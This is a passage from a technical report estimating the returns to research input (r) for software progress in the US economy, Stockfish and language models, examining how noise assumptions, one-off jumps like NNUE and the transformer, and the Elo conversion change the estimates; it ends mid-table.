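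This is the most accurate of the methods if there are many observations and the assumptions about luck are right. If they are wrong, the estimate can be wrong however long the record is. Erdil and colleagues describe two similar assumptions, and switching between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. Under one, each unit of research has its own luck, so good and bad luck tend to even out in a large team. Under the other, everyone working at the same time shares the same luck. The assumed distribution of luck also matters. Stockfish required one that allows occasional large jumps, instead of the usual bell curve.

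Even if the model fits the data well, the direction of cause and effect remains uncertain. Funders may put money into a field because it looks promising, so progress may lead to more research input as well as result from it. Economists usually handle this with an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in the case of Stockfish but found nothing convincing.

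### The US productivity record

Erdil and colleagues tested maximum likelihood on data that Bloom and colleagues assembled for the US economy. Efficiency here is total factor productivity, a measure of how much output the economy gets from its labour and capital. Research input is investment in intellectual property, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. The data cover 1948 to 2014, which gives 67 yearly values and 66 year-to-year changes.

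The two series have a correlation of 0.974. Since 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, the 66 data points are worth only about 3 for telling λ and β apart. The results are as imprecise as that would suggest:

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r = λ/β | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, counting only runs with λ above 0 | 0.251 (median) | 0.056 |

The standard errors come from bootstrapping, which involved repeating the fit 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. The standard error of 17.4 for r isn't meaningful, because r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers and can become enormous when the denominator is near zero. Erdil and colleagues say that the true standard error is infinite. Six of the 100 runs also gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. With those runs removed, the estimate of r is quite precise.

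That precision depends on assuming that research input matters, and the data barely support that assumption. Erdil and colleagues compared their model's best fit with its best fit when λ is set to zero, which means research input has no effect. If that were true, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time. The bootstrap runs suggest about 6%, and both figures are above the usual 5% threshold.

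The correlation again explains this. Productivity that grows steadily for reasons unrelated to the number of researchers looks almost the same as productivity that grows steadily because more and more researchers are working on harder and harder problems. Most economists have other reasons to believe that research raises productivity, and anyone who shares that belief can accept an r of about 0.25, but support for the belief has to come from outside this record. The writer Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and colleagues depend too much on how they measured research. Erdil and colleagues think the weak fit strengthens that criticism.

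This problem is worse for AI. Its inputs and efficiency have also risen together, but over a much shorter period, and studies usually report efficiency as a single average growth rate.

### Bayesian updating on one growth rate

With so little data, the likelihood has no single best set of parameters. Bayesian updating gets around this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood:

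P(parameters | data) ∝ L(data | parameters) × P(parameters)

Erdil and colleagues chose a vague prior in which λ and β each have a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The implied prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, so it gives even odds that r exceeds 1.

Erdil and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of software. Computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are fields of AI. SAT solvers work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as scheduling deliveries. They measured research input by counting the distinct authors in each field in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

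| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Growth ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four median estimates of r are above 1. The probability that r is above 1 is more than 75% for both computer vision and reinforcement learning, and close to 50% for linear programming. The prior put this probability at 50%, so the increases come from the data.

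SAT solvers have the highest r even though their efficiency grew much more slowly than computer vision's. The growth ratio implies that the number of SAT authors rose at a continuous rate of only about 0.08 a year, compared with 0.64 in computer vision. The output figure for SAT solvers is also the least direct of the four, because it combines a study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. SAT solvers have the only interval that lies entirely above 1, and that result therefore depends on an approximate comparison with Moore's law.

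One data point narrows the estimate of r much more than the estimates of the exponents λ and β. For computer vision, the top of the 90% interval for r is three times the bottom, while the intervals for λ (0.29 to 6.0) and β (0.22 to 4.1) each still span a factor of about 20.

The prior still influences the results. Every median is lower than the growth ratio, and for linear programming the median is 1.08 while the ratio is 1.51. This is probably partly because the prior also has to assume an initial pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters, because when progress is much slower than the assumed pace, the calculation tends to attribute the gap to diminishing returns and so gives a lower r. A different but equally reasonable assumption could have produced a different median from the same data.

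The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats each growth rate as exact. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the doubling time in computer vision runs from 4 to 25 months, which would give growth ratios from 3.3 down to 0.52. That range is wider than the published interval for r, even before accounting for uncertainty in the author counts or the Jones model. Epoch AI points out that nobody can test how well the model fits with only one data point, and gives more weight to its Stockfish estimate for that reason.

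A single growth rate also doesn't show how much each discovery contributed. Doubling every nine months for ten years gives about 13.3 doublings, or a gain of roughly 10,000-fold. Suppose one new design supplied a tenfold gain, and we want to know what r would be without it. The growth rate doesn't show when that gain occurred or how large it was, so its size has to come from another source. Removing it takes away 3.3 of the 13.3 doublings and lowers the growth ratio from 1.45 to 1.09. The Bayesian interval doesn't reflect this sensitivity, because it would be the same whether the 10,000-fold gain came from one discovery or a thousand.

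### Adding language models

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They counted papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For output, they again used average growth rates.

Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r for three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models excludes 1, and it does so narrowly.

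The exponents behind these estimates are less believable than the ratios. Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to data too limited to determine the exponents separately, but they hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. By contrast, Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves found in a 2020 survey of earlier economic studies that adding researchers brings fairly strong diminishing returns.

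This matters because some forecasts use the exponents directly. Chan and colleagues use the average exponents, 1.40 and 1.01, and assume that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Progress then becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. Halving both exponents would fit steady past growth equally well, but the same speedup would take about 32 months.

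### A calculation from one company's inputs

To include computing power, Ho and Whitfill made a separate estimate from the staff and compute of OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They weighted the inputs by spending, as Cunningham and colleagues later did:

r = g_A / (S_E g_E + S_L g_L)

All growth rates are in natural-log units per year:

- Efficiency growth, g_A, is 1.1, a factor of 3 a year.
- Compute growth, g_E, is 1.3, a factor of 3.7.
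- Staff growth, g_L, is 0.85, a factor of 2.3.
- The compute weight, S_E, is 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff.

The denominator is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of just over 0.95.

The weights come from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the compute share 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include stock compensation, and use a broader definition of research spending. They take the average. The choice hardly changes r, which is 0.99 with the lower share and 0.93 with the higher one.

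Efficiency growth affects r far more. With the same denominator, the original 95% limits for efficiency growth in language models, 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year, give values of r from 0.51 to 1.6.

Newer figures for compute can also move r across the threshold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With the other inputs unchanged, OpenAI's rate gives an r of 1.08 and Anthropic's gives 0.91.

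These are growth rates of spending, and a dollar buys more computation every year. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.3 also comes from spending data. If it is the growth rate of dollars spent, and computation gets 30% cheaper each year, then the amount of computation grows at 1.66 a year and r falls to 0.79.

### Why the two approaches give different answers

For language models, r is about 1.9 when research input is measured by paper counts, and about half that when it is measured by OpenAI's inputs. Both calculations use estimates of efficiency growth from the same line of research, so most of the gap must come from the denominator, the growth rate of research input. If efficiency triples each year, the r from paper counts implies that research input grows at about 0.6 a year, compared with 1.15 for OpenAI.

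Compute explains part of the difference because it grew faster than staff. With OpenAI's staff as the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3, so leaving out compute is enough to put the estimate for OpenAI above the threshold. A newer estimate from Tadepalli also uses only staff. It pools four measures of efficiency and gets a growth rate of 0.92 a year, against staff growth of 0.85 to 0.88, so the ratio is between 1.05 and 1.08. One of the four measures tracks the computation needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. By that measure alone, efficiency grew at 1.17 a year, which would raise the ratio to between 1.3 and 1.4.

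The two approaches also cover different groups of people. Paper counts cover an entire field, including universities, while the OpenAI estimate covers a single company that grew very quickly after the release of ChatGPT. If research elsewhere grew more slowly, leaving it out makes the OpenAI estimate too low. Paper counts make r too high if companies publish a shrinking share of their work. The true value for language models could easily lie between the two estimates.

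The calculation for OpenAI also covers only about three years and assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate weak, and suggest that reasoning models may have sped up progress. If progress did speed up, the equation from Cunningham and colleagues implies that the ratio underestimates r. If β is about 1 and the growth rate of efficiency was rising by 20% a year, the correction raises r by about 0.16, from just over 0.95 to 1.1.

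## How one large jump affects the estimate: the Stockfish chess engine

The effect of a single large gain on r is easiest to calculate for the growth-ratio estimate. Over a whole record, that estimate is

r ≈ ln(A_end/A_start) / ln(I_end/I_start)

If one gain multiplied efficiency by J, removing it gives

r without the jump ≈ [ln(A_end/A_start) − ln J] / ln(I_end/I_start)

The estimate therefore falls by ln J divided by ln(I_end/I_start). The denominator is the growth rate of input multiplied by the length of the record, so the same jump changes the estimate more when the record is short or input grew slowly. For example, if input grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, removing a tenfold gain (ln J = 2.3) lowers r by 0.92 for a five-year record but by only 0.23 for a twenty-year one. If input grew at 0.1 a year, removing the same gain from a five-year record would lower r by 4.6.

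Slow input growth also makes the original estimate larger, so the proportional change doesn't depend on input at all. The proportional change is ln J divided by ln(A_end/A_start), which is the jump's share of total progress on a logarithmic scale. The jump's date doesn't matter either, because the formula uses only the first and last points in the record, although it does matter in a fit to the full series.

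### The chess engine's record

Stockfish's developers measure the strength of successive versions in thousands of games. Erdil and colleagues got 255 observations of efficiency from these measurements. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform, where volunteers' computers play games to test whether a proposed change helps.

The developers report strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Erdil and colleagues converted a gain of ΔElo points into an efficiency factor with the formula

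efficiency factor = exp(ΔElo / 142.987)

A gain of 10 Elo then counts as 7% more efficiency, and a gain of 99 Elo as a doubling. The constant matches a figure in *Useful data*, a page of the project's wiki, which equates a 1% increase in speed with 1.43 Elo in games of about a minute per player. The wiki recommends that figure only for speedups below about 5%.

On this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 0.55 a year, while the number of tests, averaged over the previous 30 days, grew by 0.23 a year. The developers reported similar progress when they announced version 14. They said the engine had improved by about 80 Elo a year over the previous five years, which converts to efficiency growth of 0.56 a year.

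The largest jump came in August 2020. A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and needs a score for each position it reaches. Stockfish had calculated this score with a formula that experts wrote by hand using chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. The developers then added a small neural network, NNUE, to do the scoring. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, contributors trained the network on the scores the engine gave millions of positions after searching a moderate number of moves ahead.

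NNUE stands, in reverse order, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the engine ran 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo, according to *Useful data*.

The input series, which counts Fishtest tests, omits part of the work behind this jump. Programmers first developed NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess, and others ported it to Stockfish. The series leaves out their earlier work and the computation used to train the networks, except for any tests of the results on Fishtest.

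### The size of the jump

When the developers merged the network into Stockfish, they ran 60,000 games against the old scoring formula and measured a gain of 92.8 Elo, with a margin of error of 2.1. With the engine running on eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5. These are the cleanest measurements of the change itself. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki, credits another 20 Elo to a patch later that month, which used the network only in positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster handwritten formula elsewhere.

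Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported the difference between the last release without the network and the first one with it. Stockfish's release note attributes this difference to NNUE and to "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". The developers deleted the handwritten formula in August 2023, and by then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the wiki text quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. That second difference also includes three years of improvements to the networks, so it is closer to a measure of everything that followed from NNUE than of one jump.

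The table applies the formula to each figure, with the gain spread over a record of about ten years. The original growth ratio is 0.55/0.23, or 2.4.

| Gain removed | Elo | J | Efficiency growth left, per year | Growth ratio left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the network, August 2020 | 93 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 | 130 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Network against handwritten formula, 2023 | 250 | 5.7 | 0.38 | 1.6 |

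These are all well above the 0.825 that Erdil and colleagues estimated by maximum likelihood. To bring the growth ratio down that far, the jump would have to account for about 3.6 of the 5.5 units of logarithmic growth in the record. A jump of that size would be a 37-fold gain in efficiency, or about 515 Elo, which is more than five times the gain the developers measured when they added the network.

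### How the noise assumption sets the weight of a jump

In a maximum likelihood fit, a jump's influence depends on how probable large gains are under the model. The most familiar noise model is Gaussian (the bell curve), under which large deviations are extremely rare. With 5.5 units of growth spread over 255 observations, the average step is worth about 3 Elo, so the jump was about 30 times the average step. If the standard deviation of ordinary steps is also about 3 Elo, the jump is around 30 standard deviations from the expected result, and its probability under a Gaussian model is practically zero.

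Maximum likelihood estimation can fit the jump in two ways, and both distort the results. It can raise the estimated noise. In this example, the single jump would roughly double the estimated standard deviation, so the ordinary steps would carry less than a quarter of their former weight in determining β and λ, as if there were fewer than 60 of them. It can also adjust β and λ so that the model predicts faster progress around 2020. Efficiency was already high by then, so the easiest adjustment is probably to lower β, which raises r. Erdil and colleagues warn that assuming Gaussian noise can bias estimates for series with jumps, but they don't give the size or direction of the bias for Stockfish.

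They therefore used a family of distributions called stable distributions, which includes the bell curve as a special case. With some simplification, their equation for the progress between two observations is

[A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β] / β ≈ μN + c A(t1)^(β − β/α) N^(1/α) S

Here N is ∫ I^λ dt, the accumulated research effort between the two dates, and μN is the expected progress from it. S is a random draw, c sets the size of the noise, and α (alpha) determines how often S is very large. When α = 2, S follows a bell curve and the noise grows with the square root of N. When α is smaller, large draws are more common and cancel each other less, so the noise grows faster than the square root of N.

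Under a bell curve, a jump of 30 standard deviations is less likely than one of 15 by a factor of more than 10^146. Under a stable distribution with α = 1.5, doubling an already large jump makes it only about six times less likely. A fit that uses the stable distribution can therefore attribute the jump to rare luck without changing β and λ much.

Erdil and colleagues also set the distribution's skewness to its maximum, which allows sudden large gains but not sudden large losses. This suits software whose developers test a change before accepting it, since they would reject one that made the engine much weaker. Erdil and colleagues didn't report the fitted value of α. In the histories they simulated from the fitted model, jumps like the one in 2020 were still rather uncommon.

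### The fit and its tests

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a 12% chance that the true value is above 1. Epoch AI considers this "weak evidence" against a software intelligence explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

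Both exponents can be estimated much more precisely for Stockfish than for the US economy, because tests and efficiency did not rise in step. The data also give some evidence that research input matters. Erdil and colleagues again compared the fit with one in which λ is zero, meaning research input has no effect. If λ were zero, a difference in fit this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 13% for US productivity.

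λ is five standard errors above zero, which would normally correspond to a probability far below 0.4%. The discrepancy may only reflect an unusually shaped likelihood, but the standard errors may also be too small. If they are, the uncertainty in r is larger than 0.15.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the observations and compared their predictions for the remaining 20%. The version with a free λ gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did (a log-likelihood difference of 2.79 nats), which they call only a slight advantage.

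They chose the 80% cutoff so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cutoff, both versions gave an α close to 2, because progress before the jump looked almost Gaussian. The jump would then have dominated the comparison, and whichever version happened to have the slightly lower α would have won. The comparison would have tested how well each version allowed for surprises, and would have shown little about whether more testing produces more progress.

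Before August 2020, someone fitting the same model would have found almost no sign that a jump of 90 Elo was possible. The evidence for frequent large gains in Stockfish comes almost entirely from that one event, so the model's estimate of how often they occur is weak.

### Why the growth ratio is so much higher

Most of the gap between 2.4 and 0.825 comes from the growth ratio's assumption of steady growth, because the fitted exponents imply that Stockfish's progress was slowing down. The equation for the error in the ratio, introduced in the previous section, makes it possible to calculate how much this matters:

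d(log g_A)/dt = λ g_I − β g_A = 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17

At these average growth rates, the pace of progress should fall by about 17% a year. Dividing 0.17 by β g_I gives 1.57, and adding 0.825 gives the growth ratio of 2.4. According to the fitted model, about two thirds of this ratio reflects progress that was faster than the growth in testing could sustain.

Under the integrated Jones equation, if testing grew smoothly at 0.23 a year for ten years and there were no random shocks, efficiency growth would have to fall from about 1.6 a year to about 0.3 to produce the total gain. This is equivalent to a fall from about 235 Elo a year to 42. If testing kept growing at the same rate, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 0.825 × 0.23, or 0.19 a year.

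Ten years was too short for the starting level to stop affecting the ratio, partly because λ is low. Testing grew tenfold over the decade, but I^λ, which drives progress in the model, grew only 2.5-fold, so the most recent research did not dominate the accumulated total.

The ratio also uses only the first and last values of an uneven input series. If the final month had included 20% more tests, yearly input growth would have been about 0.25 and the ratio would have been 2.2. This would change the ratio more than half as much as removing the neural network's initial gain.

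Match results between releases give some independent support for a slowdown before 2020. *Useful data* includes a tournament of very fast games, with five seconds per player plus a small increment per move. With one set of openings, Stockfish 8 was 96 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7, and the next three releases added 47, 57 and 32. Stockfish 12, the first with the network, added 174. The releases were not evenly spaced, so these are not yearly rates, but the results before Stockfish 12 suggest that gains were getting harder to find under the old scoring method.

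The gains stayed above their earlier level after the jump. Stockfish 13, 14 and 15 added 71, 77 and 74 Elo. Part of this came from better networks, and the Stockfish 14 announcement credits two major advances in their design and training. The switch to NNUE thus produced a one-time gain and also made further improvements possible. The jump-removal formula removes only the one-time gain.

### What removing the jump would do to the fit

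Neither the paper by Erdil and colleagues nor its appendices include a refit without the jump, so there is no published value of r to compare with 0.825. There are two ways to do such a refit, and they give the same growth ratio but different results for the Jones model.

An analyst could drop the interval containing the jump and leave the later efficiency levels unchanged. In the model, the improved engine would still be harder to improve further. With β = 0.476, a 1.9-fold efficiency gain should slow later progress to 73% of the pace it would otherwise have had. Alternatively, the analyst could divide all later efficiency levels by J, as if the jump had never happened, which also removes the expected slowdown.

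The standard error gives a rough limit on how much dropping the interval could change the estimate of r. The most common form of bootstrapping repeats the fit on random samples of the observations, drawing some more than once and leaving others out. Each observation is missing from about 37% of the samples. If Erdil and colleagues used this form, more than a third of their 100 fits did not include the jump. If average r differed by more than about 0.3 between the fits with and without the jump, that difference alone would have produced a standard error above 0.15. Dropping the interval therefore probably changes r by less than 0.3, though the change could still be large enough to put r above 1 or well below it.

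For the second method, comparing the Jones equation at two dates gives

r = λ ln(A2/A1) / [ln(g1/g2) + λ ln(I2/I1)]

where g1 and g2 are the growth rates of efficiency at the two dates. Suppose that efficiency rose by 4 units on the logarithmic scale between a date early in the record and one after the jump. Taking out the 0.65 units that came from adding the network leaves 3.35. If λ, the growth rates and the inputs stay the same, r falls in proportion, from 0.825 to 0.69. This is a change of less than one standard error. A real refit would also change λ, so the figure is only a guide to the likely size of the effect.

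### The conversion from Elo to efficiency

The constant in the Elo formula affects r more than the jump does. With a smaller constant, each Elo point represents a larger efficiency gain, which stretches the whole efficiency series on a logarithmic scale. Stretching the series by a factor of k multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by k, divides β by k, and leaves λ unchanged, so the growth ratio and the fitted r are both multiplied by k.

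The figure of 142.987 is probably too large for big gains. When the developers gave one copy of Stockfish eight times as much thinking time as another, in games that started from a minute per player, it gained 218 Elo. The formula converts 218 Elo into a factor of 4.6 instead of 8. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, guessed that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12, while the formula gives only 2.5.

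The efficiency gain that each Elo point represents also seems to have grown as the engine improved. In the tournament of very fast games, a 20% advantage in thinking time added 38 Elo for Stockfish 7 but only about 25 for Stockfish 15. Using a fixed constant to convert Elo to efficiency therefore understates recent gains, which exaggerates the slowdown and makes r too low.

Elo differences depend on the test conditions as well. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo with one collection of opening positions and by 72 with another. *Useful data* therefore suggests comparing engines by how much extra thinking time the weaker one needs to match the stronger one. By that measure, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long in short games and 16 times as long in longer ones. The formula would convert 164 Elo into a factor of only 3.1.

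The match with eight times the thinking time implies a constant of about 105, which would multiply every estimate of r by 1.36. The growth ratio would rise from 2.4 to 3.3, and the maximum likelihood estimate from 0.825 to 1.13, which is across the threshold. That match was one test of an older version, so 105 may not be the right constant for the whole record. But the correction is about twice as large as the estimated effect of removing the network's initial gain, and it moves r in the opposite direction.

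## One-off gains in language models

Adding a neural network to Stockfish made the engine about twice as efficient, and its developers could measure the gain by playing games with and without the network. Two changes to language models appear to have produced far larger gains. These gains are harder to measure because they depend on how much computation goes into training, and training runs have grown enormously since researchers made the changes.

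### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Until 2017, the usual language model was a recurrent neural network, often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It reads text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each word. That memory has to hold anything the network uses from earlier in the text, and during training the network can't process a word until it has processed the one before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each word directly with all the earlier ones instead of keeping a running memory. During training, it can process every position in a passage at once.

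The second change was a correction to the advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra computation into size. By their formula, ten times the computation called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. The correction became known as Chinchilla, after their model. Later studies attributed the earlier error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested, and partly to the team's leaving some parameters out of the count.

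Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed a 60-fold efficiency gain to the transformer. They estimated total progress between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, so the transformer accounts for 41% of it on a logarithmic scale. By the jump-removal formula from the previous section, excluding the transformer would lower a growth-ratio estimate of r by the same 41%. Ho and colleagues treated the Chinchilla correction separately, with a formula for its gain.

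### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the most direct attempt to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a system to see how much it contributed. For each change to their baseline, a small transformer, they measured how much computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

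Most of the gains were small. Newer activation functions and ways of encoding word positions helped a little, and the common learning-rate schedules performed nearly the same. Better normalization (keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range) and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave larger gains, but each was still less than twofold.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results, including the switch from an LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Removing gains from a record by subtracting ln J for each one assumes that the gains multiply. In this case, the separate logarithms add up to 3.1 but the logarithm of the combined gain is 2.1, so subtracting the separately measured gains would remove about 50% more than the changes contributed together.

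Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for three other kinds of improvement. They credited mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with about a twofold gain, better ways of splitting text into units with about 1.6-fold, and better data with up to threefold. All the improvements they counted, including these three, came to 76-fold at small scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times that total.

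### Why the transformer's gain grows with scale

The experiments may have been too small to show the missing factor, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also built a "retro" transformer, with four components changed back to early versions.

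They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached for a given amount of training computation, C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation increases. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation the LSTM needs to match a transformer:

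C_LSTM / C_transformer = constant × C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's training computation makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. If the two designs had equal exponents, the advantage would be the same at every scale. The modern and retro transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so the advantage of one over the other is nearly constant.

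The experiments measured a 7.9-fold advantage for the transformer over the LSTM at a fairly poor loss and a 29-fold advantage at a better one. Extrapolating to the computation used in 2017 gives about 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold figure from Ho and colleagues. By 2023, when a notable model on the trend line used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the extrapolated gain was 352-fold. Training bigger models was enough to increase the transformer's advantage over those six years, without any new invention.

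The Chinchilla correction is also a scale-dependent gain. Kaplan's recipe was close to the best one at the scale his team tested, but got worse as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives gains of 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3-fold at 10^23. The formula assumes that developers followed the Kaplan recipe before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company that built them knows whether they did.

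Combining the parts at 2023 scale gives the following totals:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times as large. The difference could come from better data and text splitting, which Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves out, from many small innovations that nobody tested, or from an error in the exponents.

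### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest step is extrapolating from small experiments to much larger training runs. In a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI's Anson Ho objected that it used LSTM runs of less than 10^17 operations to infer gains at 10^23. The relationship between gains and scale might be different at larger scales. Ho attributes the small size of the experiments to a shortage of computing power. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

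A small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If research input grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, the figure calculated earlier from OpenAI's staff and compute, those totals would give an r of 0.49 and 0.83. When they kept the coefficients fixed instead, which also changes the predicted loss inside the tested range, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so the paper's finding about the sources of progress is more robust than its estimate of the total.

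The comparison might also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap. They did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the single-layer version they used.

Other critics think the paper may understate scale dependence. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain kept growing with computation. Using 7 instead of 2 for mixture-of-experts would raise the total gain to about 11,800-fold. The transformer's share would fall from 72% to 63%, but scale-dependent changes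 together would supply 97%.

Ho's main alternative explanation is better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs, yet progress of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data can explain that improvement, unlike a gain that comes from scaling up. But the effect of data may also change with scale. Forethought cites one study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but eventually hurt large ones.

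A later measurement suggests that progress at small scale can be fast when people concentrate on it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. This 33-fold gain came in 82 documented steps averaging 4.4% each. If that took about two years, training became nearly six times faster each year.

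None of those steps was a discovery as big as the transformer. METR roughly estimates that each 1% of speedup took 16 hours of human work, including time spent on ideas that failed, which implies about 5,600 hours for the whole series. But the contest measures time rather than the number of operations, so code that keeps the chips busier also counts as a gain, and the contest's rate is not directly comparable with the others here.

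### Returns at different rates of progress

Cunningham and colleagues summarize the scale-dependence result as two rates for pretraining, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The lower rate fits the 76-fold total for small models over 11 years. The higher rate is above both the 2.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues give in their revised text and the 2.23-fold implied by an earlier version.

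The table divides each rate, in natural-log units, by the same input growth of 1.15 a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the rate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.35 |
| 2.1-fold | Pretraining at the 2023 frontier, revised figure | 0.64 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the frontier, as Cunningham and colleagues report it | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, from the statistical model of Ho and colleagues | 0.95 |
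| 10-fold | All training, including post-training (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 2.0 |

The highest value of r is almost six times the lowest, and the threshold of 1 falls between the last two rows. The rows differ in scale, stage of training and method, so the table does not isolate the effect of excluding a one-off gain. The 1.5-fold rate still includes the transformer, but only its modest benefit in small models. The 10-fold rate is higher mainly because it covers post-training and relies on different evidence.

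### Removing one gain from a single set of totals

The 3,360-fold total and its parts come from the same study, scale and period, which allows a cleaner test of how much r depends on each part. The test is to divide the total by each part in turn and spread the remaining gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

| Gain removed | Total left | Gain per year | r if input grew at 1.15 | r if input grew at 0.6 |
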